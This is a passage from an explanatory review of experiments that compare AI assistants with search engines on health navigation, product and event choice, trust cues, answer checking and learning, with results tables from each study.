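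A second experiment found a smaller difference between the two kinds of tool. Simmich, Ross and Russell (2025), in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models*, asked 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, to complete eight tasks about finding their way around the health system, using either Microsoft's free Copilot or Google. In one scenario, a man who uses a wheelchair needed help with the cost of travelling to look for work. Participants had to find out who qualifies for a mobility allowance, then find a telephone number that somebody who struggles with English could call.

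People using Copilot averaged 68.2% and those using Google 65.9%. These are the six tasks where the scores differed most:

| Task | Copilot | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Name the service that handles aged-care applications | 84% | 58% |
| List conditions for the mobility allowance | 4.67 of 6 | 3.43 of 6 |
| Give the right helpline number | 64% | 79% |
| Give the name and address of a nearby mental health centre | 53% | 69% |
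| Identify the right travel subsidy | 86% | 80% |
| Give contact details for the subsidy | 40% | 50% |

Only the first two differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Google's users did better on all three tasks that asked for an address or contact details, but each of those gaps could be due to chance. The pattern does match what people reported doing. *Laypeople’s Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines* (Mendel, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 281 Americans who used both tools for health in early 2024. They used the two about equally for symptoms, but 112 of them used a search engine for administrative questions and only 60 used an assistant.

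Copilot's advantage may come partly from the scoring, which gave credit for correct information but did not deduct for errors. Its users wrote longer answers, with a median of 158 characters compared with 65, perhaps because they could copy its text. Participants still preferred Google. They were more willing to adopt it and thought it took less effort to learn.

Two months earlier, Simmich and colleagues had also tested Copilot alone by pasting in the same tasks three times. It scored 58.2%, ten points below the people who later used it. Those users may have checked the source pages, asked follow-up questions or tried again when an answer looked wrong. Three attempts make a weak baseline, and Copilot may have improved in the meantime, but the British study found the opposite, with people scoring lower than the assistants did alone.

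The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A person can check a phone number or an eligibility rule on the government's page. Someone told that a headache might be a migraine, a tension headache or a bleed can't look up which it is, and also has to decide what to mention when asking.

### Testing the model or testing its user

Developers usually test medical models without users, and Bean and colleagues checked whether such tests would have predicted their results with users. They gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions as the scenarios. The models generally passed, but in several cases users scored below 20% with a model that scored above 80% on the exam questions.

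The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. They also varied less, and in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario they chose the right action either every time or never. Their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to how real people did on the same scenario. Simulated patients write clear messages and read the whole reply, which the real participants often failed to do.

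People may also be unable to tell a good answer from a weaker one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated health answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians saw clear differences and rated ChatGPT the most accurate and complete, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The lay group was small and mostly young and European, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the trouble the British participants had in sorting the suggestions they received.

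Newer models still give wrong advice, even when tested alone. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 short cases to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each, and had them choose between emergency care, other medical care and self-care. The best model got 74% right. Newer models were not better overall, though those that reason before answering had improved at recognising cases that need no doctor. *CARE-Bench* also cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies.

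That looks far worse than the 94.9% of emergency questions on which AI Overviews referred people appropriately, but the questions and the marking were different. Choosing the exact level of care for a written case is a stricter test than telling someone to get help. Neither result shows whether people would have sought care.

A trial listed by Syfrah comes closer to the comparison people need. Participants read one of 48 short cases and write down what they think is wrong and how soon to seek care. They then look it up with either the Chinese assistant DeepSeek or a search engine and answer again. Because everyone answers twice, the researchers can see whether each tool improved on the person's own judgement or led them to abandon a correct answer. They also tested other AI models and 33 experienced physicians on the same cases, which would show how well the models do alone, how well people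 do with each tool, and how far both fall short of a doctor.

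## Finding and choosing things with each tool

Researchers have also given people either an assistant or a search engine and had them choose a car, a phone, a theme park or a night out. Unlike the accuracy tests, these experiments show how people do on the same task with an ordinary search engine. In most of them, people finished sooner with an assistant. In the most recent one, which had real tickets at stake, they took longer.

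### Which of two cars

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service in a city. They recruited them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person compared five pairs of sport utility vehicles (SUVs), and the better vehicle in each pair was the one with more cargo space for its length:

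score = cargo space with the rear seats folded ÷ total length

In an invented example, an SUV 180 inches long with 70 cubic feet of space has 0.389 cubic feet per inch of length, and one 195 inches long with 75 cubic feet has 0.385. The smaller SUV has more space for its length, but a buyer needs four measurements and two divisions to find that out.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use either a ranked search engine built on Bing or a tool that used GPT-3.5, the best OpenAI model available to outside developers when the experiment ran in spring 2023. The GPT-3.5 tool answered in prose without searching the web or giving links, and it could not refer back to earlier questions.

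| | Search engine | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per decision | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the four ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the fifth pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The assistant halved the time, and on the ordinary pairs of vehicles the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The fifth pair deliberately included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the seats up, making the roomier vehicle look smaller.

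Of the 51 people using the assistant, 30 asked it a single question about this pair. It gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong car. Another ten asked two questions, and four of them also got a wrong answer and chose the wrong car. The 11 who asked four or more questions all received correct figures and chose correctly. Nobody who got a wrong answer asked a follow-up question about a particular vehicle or measurement. Afterwards, the assistant's users and the search engine's users rated their results equally reliable, so those who got wrong answers probably never noticed.

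How much the 47% matters depends on how often a tool makes such errors. The assistant's users were about 3 points ahead on an ordinary pair and 46 points behind on the pair with the error, so users of the two tools would be equally accurate overall if roughly one pair in 16 contained such an error (3 ÷ 49). If the 3-point lead is due to chance, the search engine's users would be more accurate however rare the errors were. Today's assistants can look up a car's dimensions, which should make this mistake rarer. The team's second experiment suggested that people check more when the tool marks doubtful figures in colour.

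### What people type

Some of the time saved came from users asking the assistant directly for the decision. Spatharioti and colleagues scored each query from 1 to 5 by counting the vehicles it named, the measurements it mentioned and any request for the ratio. Queries to the search engine averaged 1.8 and those to the assistant 3.4. Over the five tasks, the assistant's users moved towards fuller queries and the search engine's users towards simpler ones.

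Most of the 23 people who asked once and went wrong had pasted in the researchers' question, while most of the seven who asked once and got a correct answer had put it in their own words. The numbers are small and the researchers did not control who pasted, but this suggests that pasting the question saved effort and also led to errors.

Outside experiments, people rarely ask a search engine to compare products. The same team looked at Bing searches from 2022 that named any of the 25 best-selling SUVs. Of these searches, 63% named one vehicle and none of the ten most searched features, and 25% named one vehicle and one feature, such as its length. Fewer than 0.4% named two vehicles.

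This is partly habit. In the experiment, some people using Bing found all four measurements with a single query, because it returned a page that already compared the two cars. People who have learned to ask an assistant fuller questions might do better if they asked a search engine fuller questions too.

In *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning*, Guan and Wang (2025) watched five students research a topic for a class, once with Bing and once with Microsoft's Copilot. The students typed short queries into Bing. With Copilot, two pasted in the whole assignment and two relied on questions that Copilot suggested. Some stopped an answer halfway through because it was too general, and asked again. Five students are too few to show how common these behaviours are, but people pasted text in both studies.

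### Phones, theme parks and a preference for Google

Assistants did better in a much larger experiment. In *A New Era of Online Search?*, Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) gave either ChatGPT or Google to a representative US sample of 1,526 people and recorded their browsing. ChatGPT users were faster and more likely to find the right answer.

The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making* gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment, which had 1,503 participants after exclusions. Each participant had to pick the best of three smartphones or three theme parks according to set criteria. ChatGPT's lead was largest for the theme parks, where the facts were harder to find. In that task, 59% of ChatGPT users chose correctly, compared with 39% of Google users.

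Someone guessing among three parks would be right 33% of the time. If everyone who failed to work out the answer guessed, fewer than one in ten Google users had worked it out, compared with nearly two in five ChatGPT users. Google users therefore did hardly better than chance, whereas those in the car experiment were right more than nine times in ten. Published pages list every car's dimensions, often beside a rival's, and an assistant can add much more when nobody has already written the comparison.

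Only 12% of ChatGPT's users visited any other site, against 73% of Google's. Participants in the car experiment also readily accepted the assistant's answers, which badly hurt their results on the one pair where the assistant was usually wrong. In the theme-park task, relying on the answer was less of a disadvantage for ChatGPT's users than clicking through pages was for Google's.

Even so, people in the Nuremberg study said they would rather use Google in future, as did the Queensland adults who used Copilot or Google to find health services. The institute puts this down to habit and trust. People in the car experiment rated the assistant far higher, but they were rating two unbranded tools on the session they had just finished. People asked which company's product they would choose next time also draw on years of experience with Google.

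Smaller studies mostly find that people enjoy the assistant more. In *From Search to Dialogue* (2026), 120 people did learning tasks with both ChatGPT and Google, and ChatGPT scored higher on user experience and satisfaction. *ChatGPT vs. Google* (2023), an early randomised experiment, had 95 participants. According to The Decoder's *Study compares ChatGPT's and Google's search performance and user experience*, those using ChatGPT finished sooner despite typing more and rated its information more highly, but the study found it weak on fact-checking.

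The experiment closest to real car buying is also the smallest, with apparently only five participants. In *Generative AI’s aggregated knowledge versus web-based curated knowledge*, Selker and Wu (2025) recruited people who expected to buy a car soon and had them narrow the market down to two models, once with Google, once with ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, and once with both. Participants were faster with ChatGPT than with Google, and all but one preferred ChatGPT, including people who were sceptical of it at first. The exception cared more about accuracy.

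Selker and Wu also gave participants a different brief with each tool, so a difference in time could come from the brief. They asked for a safe, reliable car for an active family with Google, a luxury car for the city with ChatGPT, and an economical car for the country with both. The sessions do show clearly how much people rely on existing preferences. Participants favoured the brands their families already owned, and one was incredulous when ChatGPT's suggestions didn't match that loyalty.

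### A night out in New York

In all these tasks except Selker and Wu's, the researchers had decided what counted as the best choice. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, let participants decide. They collected listings for concerts, plays and sports fixtures on sale in New York City through Ticketmaster over two months, leaving out free events and tickets of $200 or more. This gave 4,066 events for participants in March 2026 and 3,836 for those in April. They then asked residents of New York and New Jersey to find the event they would most like to attend, and analysed results from 362 of these residents.

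Each person got one of three interfaces at random:

- **Filters:** drop-down menus for the date and the type of event (music, sports, or arts and theatre), and a search box that finds only the exact characters typed.
- **Chat:** a box for messages, with a short written reply and a list of matching events.
- **Both:** the menus and the chat side by side.

The chat used retrieval-augmented generation. One model turned the person's message into a search query, and a program found the events closest to it in meaning. A second model wrote a reply of one or two sentences and chose which of those events to show, and the software dropped any event that was not in the catalogue. In tests with 1,000 made-up queries for each catalogue, the filters found the intended event every time and the chat found it 97% to 98% of the time, so poor retrieval of known events does not explain the results below.

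### Getting people to state what an event is worth

Allu and Kagan used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method to measure how much participants valued a ticket to the event they had chosen. Each participant saw 11 rows and chose in each between the ticket and a sum of money, which rose from $0 to $50 in steps of $5. For one in every 20 participants, the computer drew a row at random and gave them whatever they had picked in it. This gave people a reason to answer carefully, which they would not have had if simply asked what the ticket was worth.

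Someone who values a ticket at $27 does best to choose the ticket in every row up to $25 and the cash from $30 upwards. If they exaggerate and keep choosing the ticket up to $40, the computer may draw the $35 row, leaving them with a $27 ticket instead of $35. If they understate the value and switch to cash at $15, it may draw the $20 row, and they get $20 instead of a ticket worth $27. Their answers never change the sums on offer, so they cannot gain by misstating the value. The recorded value was the midpoint of the step where someone switched, $27.50 in this example, or $52.50 for anyone who preferred the ticket in every row.

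| | Filters | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Time spent searching | 165 seconds | 214 seconds | 175 seconds |
| Satisfaction with the event, out of 7 | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
| Types of event searched, out of 3 | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for things not in the catalogue | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Chose one of the first ten events listed | 49% | 63% | 53% |

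People with chat alone did worst on value, time and satisfaction, and took 26% longer than the others on average. People with both tools valued their event 22% more than people with chat alone, which is unlikely to be chance. People with filters alone valued theirs 12% more than people with chat alone, but a gap of that size could easily be chance in a sample this small, as could the gap between filters and both. The evidence that chat is worse than filters therefore comes from time and satisfaction. Adding chat to the filters made no measurable difference, and about half the people who had both never typed anything.

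### Newer models made no difference

Allu and Kagan also varied the model behind the chat, using GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025), GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026). No outcome differed reliably between the models. Users of the oldest model valued their events about $5 more than users of the other two did, but this could be chance.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers' claim that platforms need not pay for the best models. The same model interpreted every participant's message, and the same program searched the catalogue. The model they varied could only sort the events it received and write a sentence or two about them, and its instructions barred it from naming any event in the reply or mentioning prices. A better model therefore had no chance to plan several searches, or to suggest a play and a basketball game to someone undecided.

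### People who were only looking

After the search, participants said whether they had started with a specific event in mind (18%), nothing particular in mind (35%) or something in between (47%). Chat's disadvantage in value came entirely from those with nothing particular in mind. They valued their choices an estimated $15.89 less with chat than with filters, and $21.14 less than with both tools together. These estimates are larger than the gaps in the recorded amounts because they allow for people whose true value was above the $50 limit.

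People who wanted a specific event lost no value with chat, but they were about a point less satisfied on seven-point scales with both the event and the search than people using filters. Only about 65 people across the three interfaces wanted a specific event. Participants were also asked about their intent after the search, and those whose chat had been unsuccessful may have been more inclined to remember having had no plan.

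The chat's instructions may have made exploring harder than necessary. Allu and Kagan give "a fun night out with friends" as an example of a request that menus can't handle, but they told the model to respond to vague messages, such as "fun things", by asking a clarifying question without searching. People who didn't know what they wanted therefore had to decide something before seeing any events. A commercial assistant might ask the same question, but it could also show a few varied suggestions with it.

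### Two explanations for chat's poor result

Allu and Kagan call their first explanation an echo chamber. Someone facing an empty chat box has to guess what the catalogue contains, and then sees only events that match the guess. One participant asked the chat for "food related events", but the catalogue had none, as the menu's three options would have shown. Nearly half of the chat users searched for something missing from the catalogue, and most stayed within one type of event.

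The counts somewhat exaggerate the difference. With a menu, one click counts as searching a new type, while a chat user has to write a new message. If a filter user scans the music listings for Taylor Swift and gives up without typing the name, the failed search isn't recorded. Across all three groups, each extra type searched was associated with a value about $2 higher, but people who explore more may be keener on going out.

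The researchers' second explanation is "prompting fatigue". They estimate that typing and waiting for replies took up 37% of a chat session and under 3% of a session with filters. People who spent more of their time this way were more likely to pick one of the first ten events. That hardly matters to someone who typed "Hamilton", because the musical will be near the top. But for someone who typed "jazz concert", the first ten are only the closest matches in wording and meaning, and the other options are further down. Among people whose queries named no particular show, artist or team, those who chose from beyond the first ten valued their event $6.70 more.

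The fatigue explanation has weaker support. Chat users spent 141 seconds looking at events and filter users spent 161, a difference that could be due to chance, so typing did not clearly reduce the total time spent reading. Allu and Kagan argue that chat users reached the list with less patience left, but accept that some may have stopped at the first ten because the rest were no better, in which case stopping was sensible.

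Neither explanation carries over directly to web search, because the comparison was with a menu of one shop's stock. Google's page also starts with an empty box, and no drop-down list could show everything on the web. A search engine does return several kinds of page for a vague query, but this experiment did not test whether that helps. The results apply most directly to shops, travel sites and streaming services deciding whether to remove their menus. Airbnb has rejected a chat interface, arguing that filters suit browsing better, while the travel sites Kayak and Expedia have adopted one. Allu and Kagan suggest that travel customers more often know what they want.

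### Why the results on speed differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how much work each task left to the person. In the car experiment, people using the search engine had to open pages, find four numbers and do the arithmetic, while the assistant did all of that for its users. In the New York experiment, the chat only fetched a list that the person still had to read, and getting it took a typed message and a wait instead of a click on a menu.

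Waiting accounts for most of the extra time. Chat users sent about four messages each and spent 40 seconds in total waiting for replies. Without that wait, they would have averaged 174 seconds, almost the same as people with both tools. A faster system could remove this delay without changing anything else about chat. The messages were short, at about 18 words in all, or fewer than five per message. Few people wrote the detailed requests that might have made the typing worthwhile.

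The tasks also differed in when a person could stop. People choosing an SUV could stop once the assistant named the better one. A tool can't determine which event a person would enjoy most, so there is always a reason to look at another page. The incentives added to this difference, because the SUV participants earned a flat $4 whatever they chose and could gain only by saving time, while the New York participants might have to spend an evening at the event they picked.

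In the experiments where people finished faster, some of the time saved came from checking less. This made no difference when the assistant was right, but led people to choose the wrong car when it was wrong.

Practice could change the result in either direction. Selker and Wu's two daily ChatGPT users were the quickest at every task, including the one with Google alone, so they may simply be quick at research. Allu and Kagan's participants used their interface once, on a desktop computer. Regular users may learn to write better requests, and chat might compare better on a phone, where drop-down menus are more awkward.

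## Checking answers and learning from them

Links in a written answer protect readers from its errors only if they open them. For a 2025 report on how AI summaries affect clicks, the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March of that year. They clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. At that rate, someone who reads three summaries a day would click a link in one about once a month.

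In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American users of AI chatbots for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). About 95% said they check answers at least some of the time. Only 39 people said they never check, and 14 said they always do. Those who checked most often searched online for confirmation or looked at the sources the chatbot gave.

The two findings can both be true. "Some of the time" could mean one answer in fifty, and people can check an answer with a second search without clicking any of its links. About 39% of survey respondents said they check when the subject is important.

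### What a link does to trust

Links also affect readers who never open them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed this in a preregistered experiment, meaning they fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. In March and April 2024, 4,927 American adults each read answers to nine questions, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime and how often adults need vaccines. The sample broadly matched the population on gender and ethnicity, but only 9% of participants were 65 or older, compared with 22% of American adults.

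All the answers came from Google's AI summaries. One group saw the plain text and knew that AI had written it. A second group saw the same text formatted as a Google featured snippet, and Li and Aral told them AI had not written it. Each of the other groups saw the AI answer with one addition. Participants rated every answer for accuracy, believability, completeness, bias and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. The table compares each version with the plain AI answer.

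| Version of the answer | Trust | Willingness to share it with a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Same text, presented as an ordinary snippet | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| With links to sources | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| With doubtful statements highlighted | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| With the share of users who found it helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| With an explanation of how the system works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

Li and Aral report that people trust AI search less than traditional search. The evidence is thin, because the gap is 0.04 on a seven-point scale. When they reshuffled people between the groups at random 500 times, about 27% of the shuffles produced a gap at least that large. The standard test had made the gap look more certain, probably because it counted nine ratings from one person as ratings from nine people. The gap in willingness to share did hold up, so people may be a little more reluctant to pass on text they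 think a machine wrote.

That gap is also the effect of a label. The group with the ordinary snippet never saw a list of results, so the experiment cannot show whether people trust ten links more than one written answer.

The finding about links is better supported, though the effect is small. To test whether the links had to be right, Li and Aral made copies of seven answers and replaced one link in each, using a broken link in five and a link to a working page on another topic in two. People trusted the answers with a bad link only 0.02 points less, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and were just as willing to share them.

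The other two answers had no correct version because Google's own text or links were already wrong. One listed ways to fight inflation but included some for fighting deflation instead, and it cited an article about deflation.

Readers had little chance of noticing a bad link unless they opened it, and the other links in the answer still worked. The experiment therefore mostly shows that people did not check the links, rather than that they found the mistake and forgave it. People who had links spent an average of about six seconds longer on each question, which would fit reading a source for one minute on one question in ten. The researchers also counted clicks, but they included clicks anywhere on the page, even on the rating buttons, so the count does not show how many people followed a link.

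Links raised trust more among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology. These readers may gain most from accurate links, but they are also the most exposed to wrong ones. In the larger audit of AI Overviews, the cited pages failed to support about one claim in nine.

### Marking the doubtful parts

A tool could also warn readers about the statements most likely to be wrong. Spatharioti and colleagues tried this in their second experiment, in which 120 people used a language model to choose between pairs of SUVs. A language model gives a probability to each piece of text it writes. The tool used these probabilities to colour every measurement in the answer, green if the probability was above 50% and red if it was not. For example, if the model wrote that a car had 47.2 cubic feet of cargo space and had given "47" a probability of 38%, the figure would appear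 in red.

One group saw both colours, one saw only red, and one saw plain text. All three groups did well on the first two pairs, where the answers were mostly right. For the third pair, the researchers set up the first answer so that it would probably contain a mistake the model was unsure about.

| Version of the answer | Chose the better car on the third pair |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
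| Red and green | 58% |

The colours doubled the success rate, but only to about half, roughly what people would get by guessing between the two cars. The wrong answer had pushed people well below that level. Asking the tool again made the difference. Of the nineteen people with plain text who asked for a full comparison on both the second and third pairs, only two followed up in any useful way. Among people who saw colours and asked for a full comparison, 5 of 24 followed up on the second pair and 15 of 31 on the third, where some figures were red.

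The experiment's design favoured the colours in two ways. The red marks matched real mistakes, and a second question nearly always got a correct answer, because the researchers had given the model the true measurements for every query except the first one on the third pair. In ordinary use, the second answer might repeat the first mistake. The researchers also warn that a model's probabilities are often badly calibrated, so figures it rates at 90% may not be right nine times in ten. They used GPT-3, an older model than in their first experiment, because OpenAI did not release these probabilities for the newer one.

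In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points, and they conclude that it does so whether the highlighted confidence is high or low. But nobody saw green highlights alone. Highlighted answers had either both green and orange marks or only orange ones, and people trusted the orange-only answers 0.34 points less than the two-colour ones. If people saw the two kinds about equally often, that difference would lower average trust by about 0.17 points, enough to explain the whole effect. Two-colour highlighting may therefore have had little or no effect on trust.

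Warnings are meant to reduce trust somewhat. The orange marks were on claims for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence online, so readers were right to doubt them. Participants rated only whole answers, so it is unclear whether they doubted only the marked claims or the rest of the answer too.

### A confidence label that means nothing

Warren and colleagues tested the effect of labels that had no connection with whether an answer was correct. In June 2025, 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly each looked at a screenshot of one chatbot exchange for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct dose.

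Some screenshots had a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or small icons for the sources. Others had icons with a phrase such as "Plant experts agree", and some had none of these. The confidence shown was unrelated to whether the answer was right. People then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

| What differed | Higher rating | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer was true | 3.78 (correct) | 3.63 (wrong) |
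| Whether it showed high or low confidence | 3.77 (high) | 3.62 (low) |

An arbitrary label affected people's judgement of an answer as much as its correctness did. Both effects were small, and it is worrying that people rated wrong answers almost as highly as correct ones. They were slightly more sceptical of the medical answers than of the others.

The researchers then told everyone whether the answer had been right, and the type of indicator stopped mattering. Trust rose by 0.45 on the five-point scale when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. It fell further if the wrong answer had come with high confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that such indicators may have limited impact in practice. The small effects support that conclusion, but their disappearance after the reveal does not, because people outside an experiment act on their first impression without being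 told whether the answer was right.

In interviews with eight users, the same team found that people interpreted confidence scores differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A reader who takes 85% to mean "already verified" has less reason to open a source than one who takes it to mean a 15% chance of error.

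### Who checks, and whether it helps

The participants in that experiment could not look anything up, but those in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) could. The researchers gave 199 people six hard factual questions with four options each and showed them a chatbot's answer to each question, which was right for three and wrong for three. Participants could click a button to open ordinary Google results or visit any other site or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

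Checking was a habit for most people. Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none, so nearly three-quarters did the same thing every time. People were just as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one. They were somewhat more likely to open a web page when they thought a question was too hard for a chatbot, but that belief also led them to reject correct answers.

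People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look outside the chat. The researchers describe this trust as an attitude that people brought with them, but they measured it after the task, so answering the six questions may have shaped it. Most people who started the survey left when asked to install the extension, and those who stayed may not be typical users.

Opening more ordinary web pages did not make people more accurate. One question asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but the wrong version of the chatbot's reply said Venezuela. Wikipedia's page on the most biodiverse countries also puts Venezuela ahead of Colombia, so anyone who checked there would have found support for the wrong answer. The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common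 misleading search results, so checking something like the current petrol price would be easier.

People who consulted other AI tools did better, and Yazan and colleagues suggest this as a way to verify answers, but their own analysis makes the advice less certain. People who generally consulted more AI sources were more accurate than people who consulted fewer, but the same person was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more. The advantage may come from the kind of person who consults more sources, or from the first extra source, with little gain from any others.

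The experiment also tested the chatbot's manner by giving half the participants neutral answers and the other half the same facts with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis throughout and a friendly offer to continue at the end. The warm version did not change how often people checked the answers. But when the answer was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version (e^0.72 = 2.05, from the statistical model). If 40% of people would agree with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, about 58% would agree with it from the warm one.

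Yazan and colleagues present this as a specific danger of warmth when a chatbot is wrong. But warmth had nearly the same estimated effect when the chatbot was right (e^0.66 = 1.93), though that result just missed the usual threshold for significance. The simplest reading is that a friendly tone makes people agree more with whatever the chatbot tells them, which helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong. Over all six questions, the warm chatbot's users were not reliably more or less accurate. Only seven people mentioned the tone when asked how they had decided what to trust, and four of them gave it as a reason to trust the chatbot less.

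### Learning a subject

People also search to understand a subject, which requires them to remember what they read and be able to use it later. In 2022, Shah and Bender objected to chat-based search partly because people learn by browsing. Experiments have since tested this, with conflicting results.

The largest body of evidence comes from *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025, *PNAS Nexus*), which reports online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants in total. People learned about a practical topic from either a language model's summary or web links, then wrote advice on it for somebody else. Those who had used the language model reported shallower knowledge and felt less invested in the advice. Their advice was sparser and less original, and recipients were less likely to adopt it. The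 pattern appeared even when both groups had the same core facts, so omissions by the language model are unlikely to explain it.

Asking people to write advice is a demanding test because it shows whether they can use what they have read. It also measures effort, so someone who knows plenty about planting vegetables but did little work to find it out may write two lines where another person writes ten. Melumad and Yun argue that reading and combining separate pages deepens knowledge, and that a finished summary removes that work.

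Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, found no such difference. They asked 194 people to research a debated statement, for instance that bottled water should be banned or that students should wear school uniforms. Half used a search engine built on results from Brave, and half used a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Before and after researching the statement, participants listed arguments for and against it and explained their own position in a few sentences.

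Search engine users listed 2.58 new arguments on average, and chatbot users listed 2.77. Search engine users scored 2.85 for the quality of their reasoning on a scale from 0 to 4, and chatbot users scored 2.82. Both differences could easily be chance. Chatbot users took longer (8 minutes against 5.5), so they listed fewer new arguments per minute. They may have found the conversation more engaging, or they may have had more text to read.

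The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The margin of error for the number of new arguments runs from about 0.4 fewer with the chatbot to 0.8 more. The researchers planned for a sample that could reliably detect a difference of half a standard deviation, which is fairly large for a study of learning. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations as reliably would take about six times as many people.

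The count of new arguments is also an imprecise measure of learning. Yu and colleagues had planned to subtract the number of arguments people gave before the search from the number they gave afterwards, but most people did not repeat their earlier arguments, so they counted only the new ones. Someone who already knew eight arguments about school uniforms could list three before the search and three different ones after it, and score three without having learned anything. That would make any difference between the tools harder to detect.

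### A week of learning about food

*Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) studied learning over a longer period. Participants spent eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning, some with ChatGPT and the rest with Google. The Google group added "-ai" to every query to remove the AI Overview, and sent screenshots as proof. Each morning, everyone received a prompt on a new subtopic, such as eating well while travelling, and had to use their assigned tool for at least ten minutes. Later in the day, they spent at least 20 minutes writing a diary about how they had looked for information.

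The final test covered three kinds of learning. People had to recall or understand facts, apply or judge them (for example, by comparing the nutritional quality of two meal plans), and create their own three-day meal plan. The researchers had first tried the test on 11 people and dropped any questions that most of them could answer from what they already knew.

On average, the ChatGPT group learned less than the Google group. The difference was clearest on questions that called for judgement, which the researchers call critical learning.

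The diaries suggest how this happened. Looking for information involves choosing where to start, following leads, telling good sources from poor ones and deciding when to stop. ChatGPT's users left much of the selection to the assistant. They then felt less in control and had to work harder to keep track of their own learning. The assistant also tended to supply finished products instead of the principles behind them. Someone who wants to eat for a fitness goal may get a useful meal plan for the week but not learn how to judge the next one. The conversational style and personalised replies also seemed to narrow what people asked about.

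The Google group used a version of Google that most people no longer see by default, so the study compared a chatbot with a list of links. It did not test a chatbot against the page that now combines a summary and links. The diary may also have changed the result. People had to spend twice as long writing about their search as they had to spend with the tool, and writing about a subject is a way of learning it. The writing could have helped either group more than the other.

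### Why the learning studies disagree

| | Debated topics | Nutrition |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One of four familiar debates | A practical skill |
| Time with the tool | 5.5 to 8 minutes, once | At least 10 minutes a day for 8 days |
| Assistant | Chatbot running GPT-5 mini | ChatGPT |
| Search engine | Results from Brave | Google without AI Overviews |
| What the researchers measured | New arguments and a short explanation | Test that included judging and writing meal plans |
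| Result | No reliable difference | ChatGPT group did worse on average |

The task probably matters most. A chatbot asked about school uniforms can list arguments for and against in one reply, and the participants then had to do the same in the test. A ready-made meal plan is much less help to somebody who has to explain which of two other plans is healthier. Melumad and Yun's participants were in a similar position, because they had to turn what they had read into their own advice.

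Prior knowledge also matters. Most adults have heard the main arguments about social media or vegetarian food, so they have little left to learn and one tool has little room to do better than another. Mittal and colleagues removed the questions people could already answer, which made a difference between tools more likely to appear.

Using a chatbot for longer could help or hurt learning. Habits such as accepting the first plan offered have more time to add up over eight days than over eight minutes, but people also get better at using a tool with practice. The ChatGPT group had a week of practice and still did worse. None of these studies tested people again weeks later, when the difference between having read a summary and having worked something out might be larger. None instructed the chatbot to teach, either. An assistant that asks the learner to compare the two meal plans before it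 comments would leave more of the work with them.

The samples also differed. About 70% of the participants in the debate study lived in Sub-Saharan Africa, mostly in South Africa, and most had a degree. Participants' own characteristics may have mattered more than the tool. Those who started with strong opinions gave fewer new arguments and weaker reasoning with both tools, although the researchers treat this as something to test in later work rather than a finding.

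### Whether the tool changes people's minds

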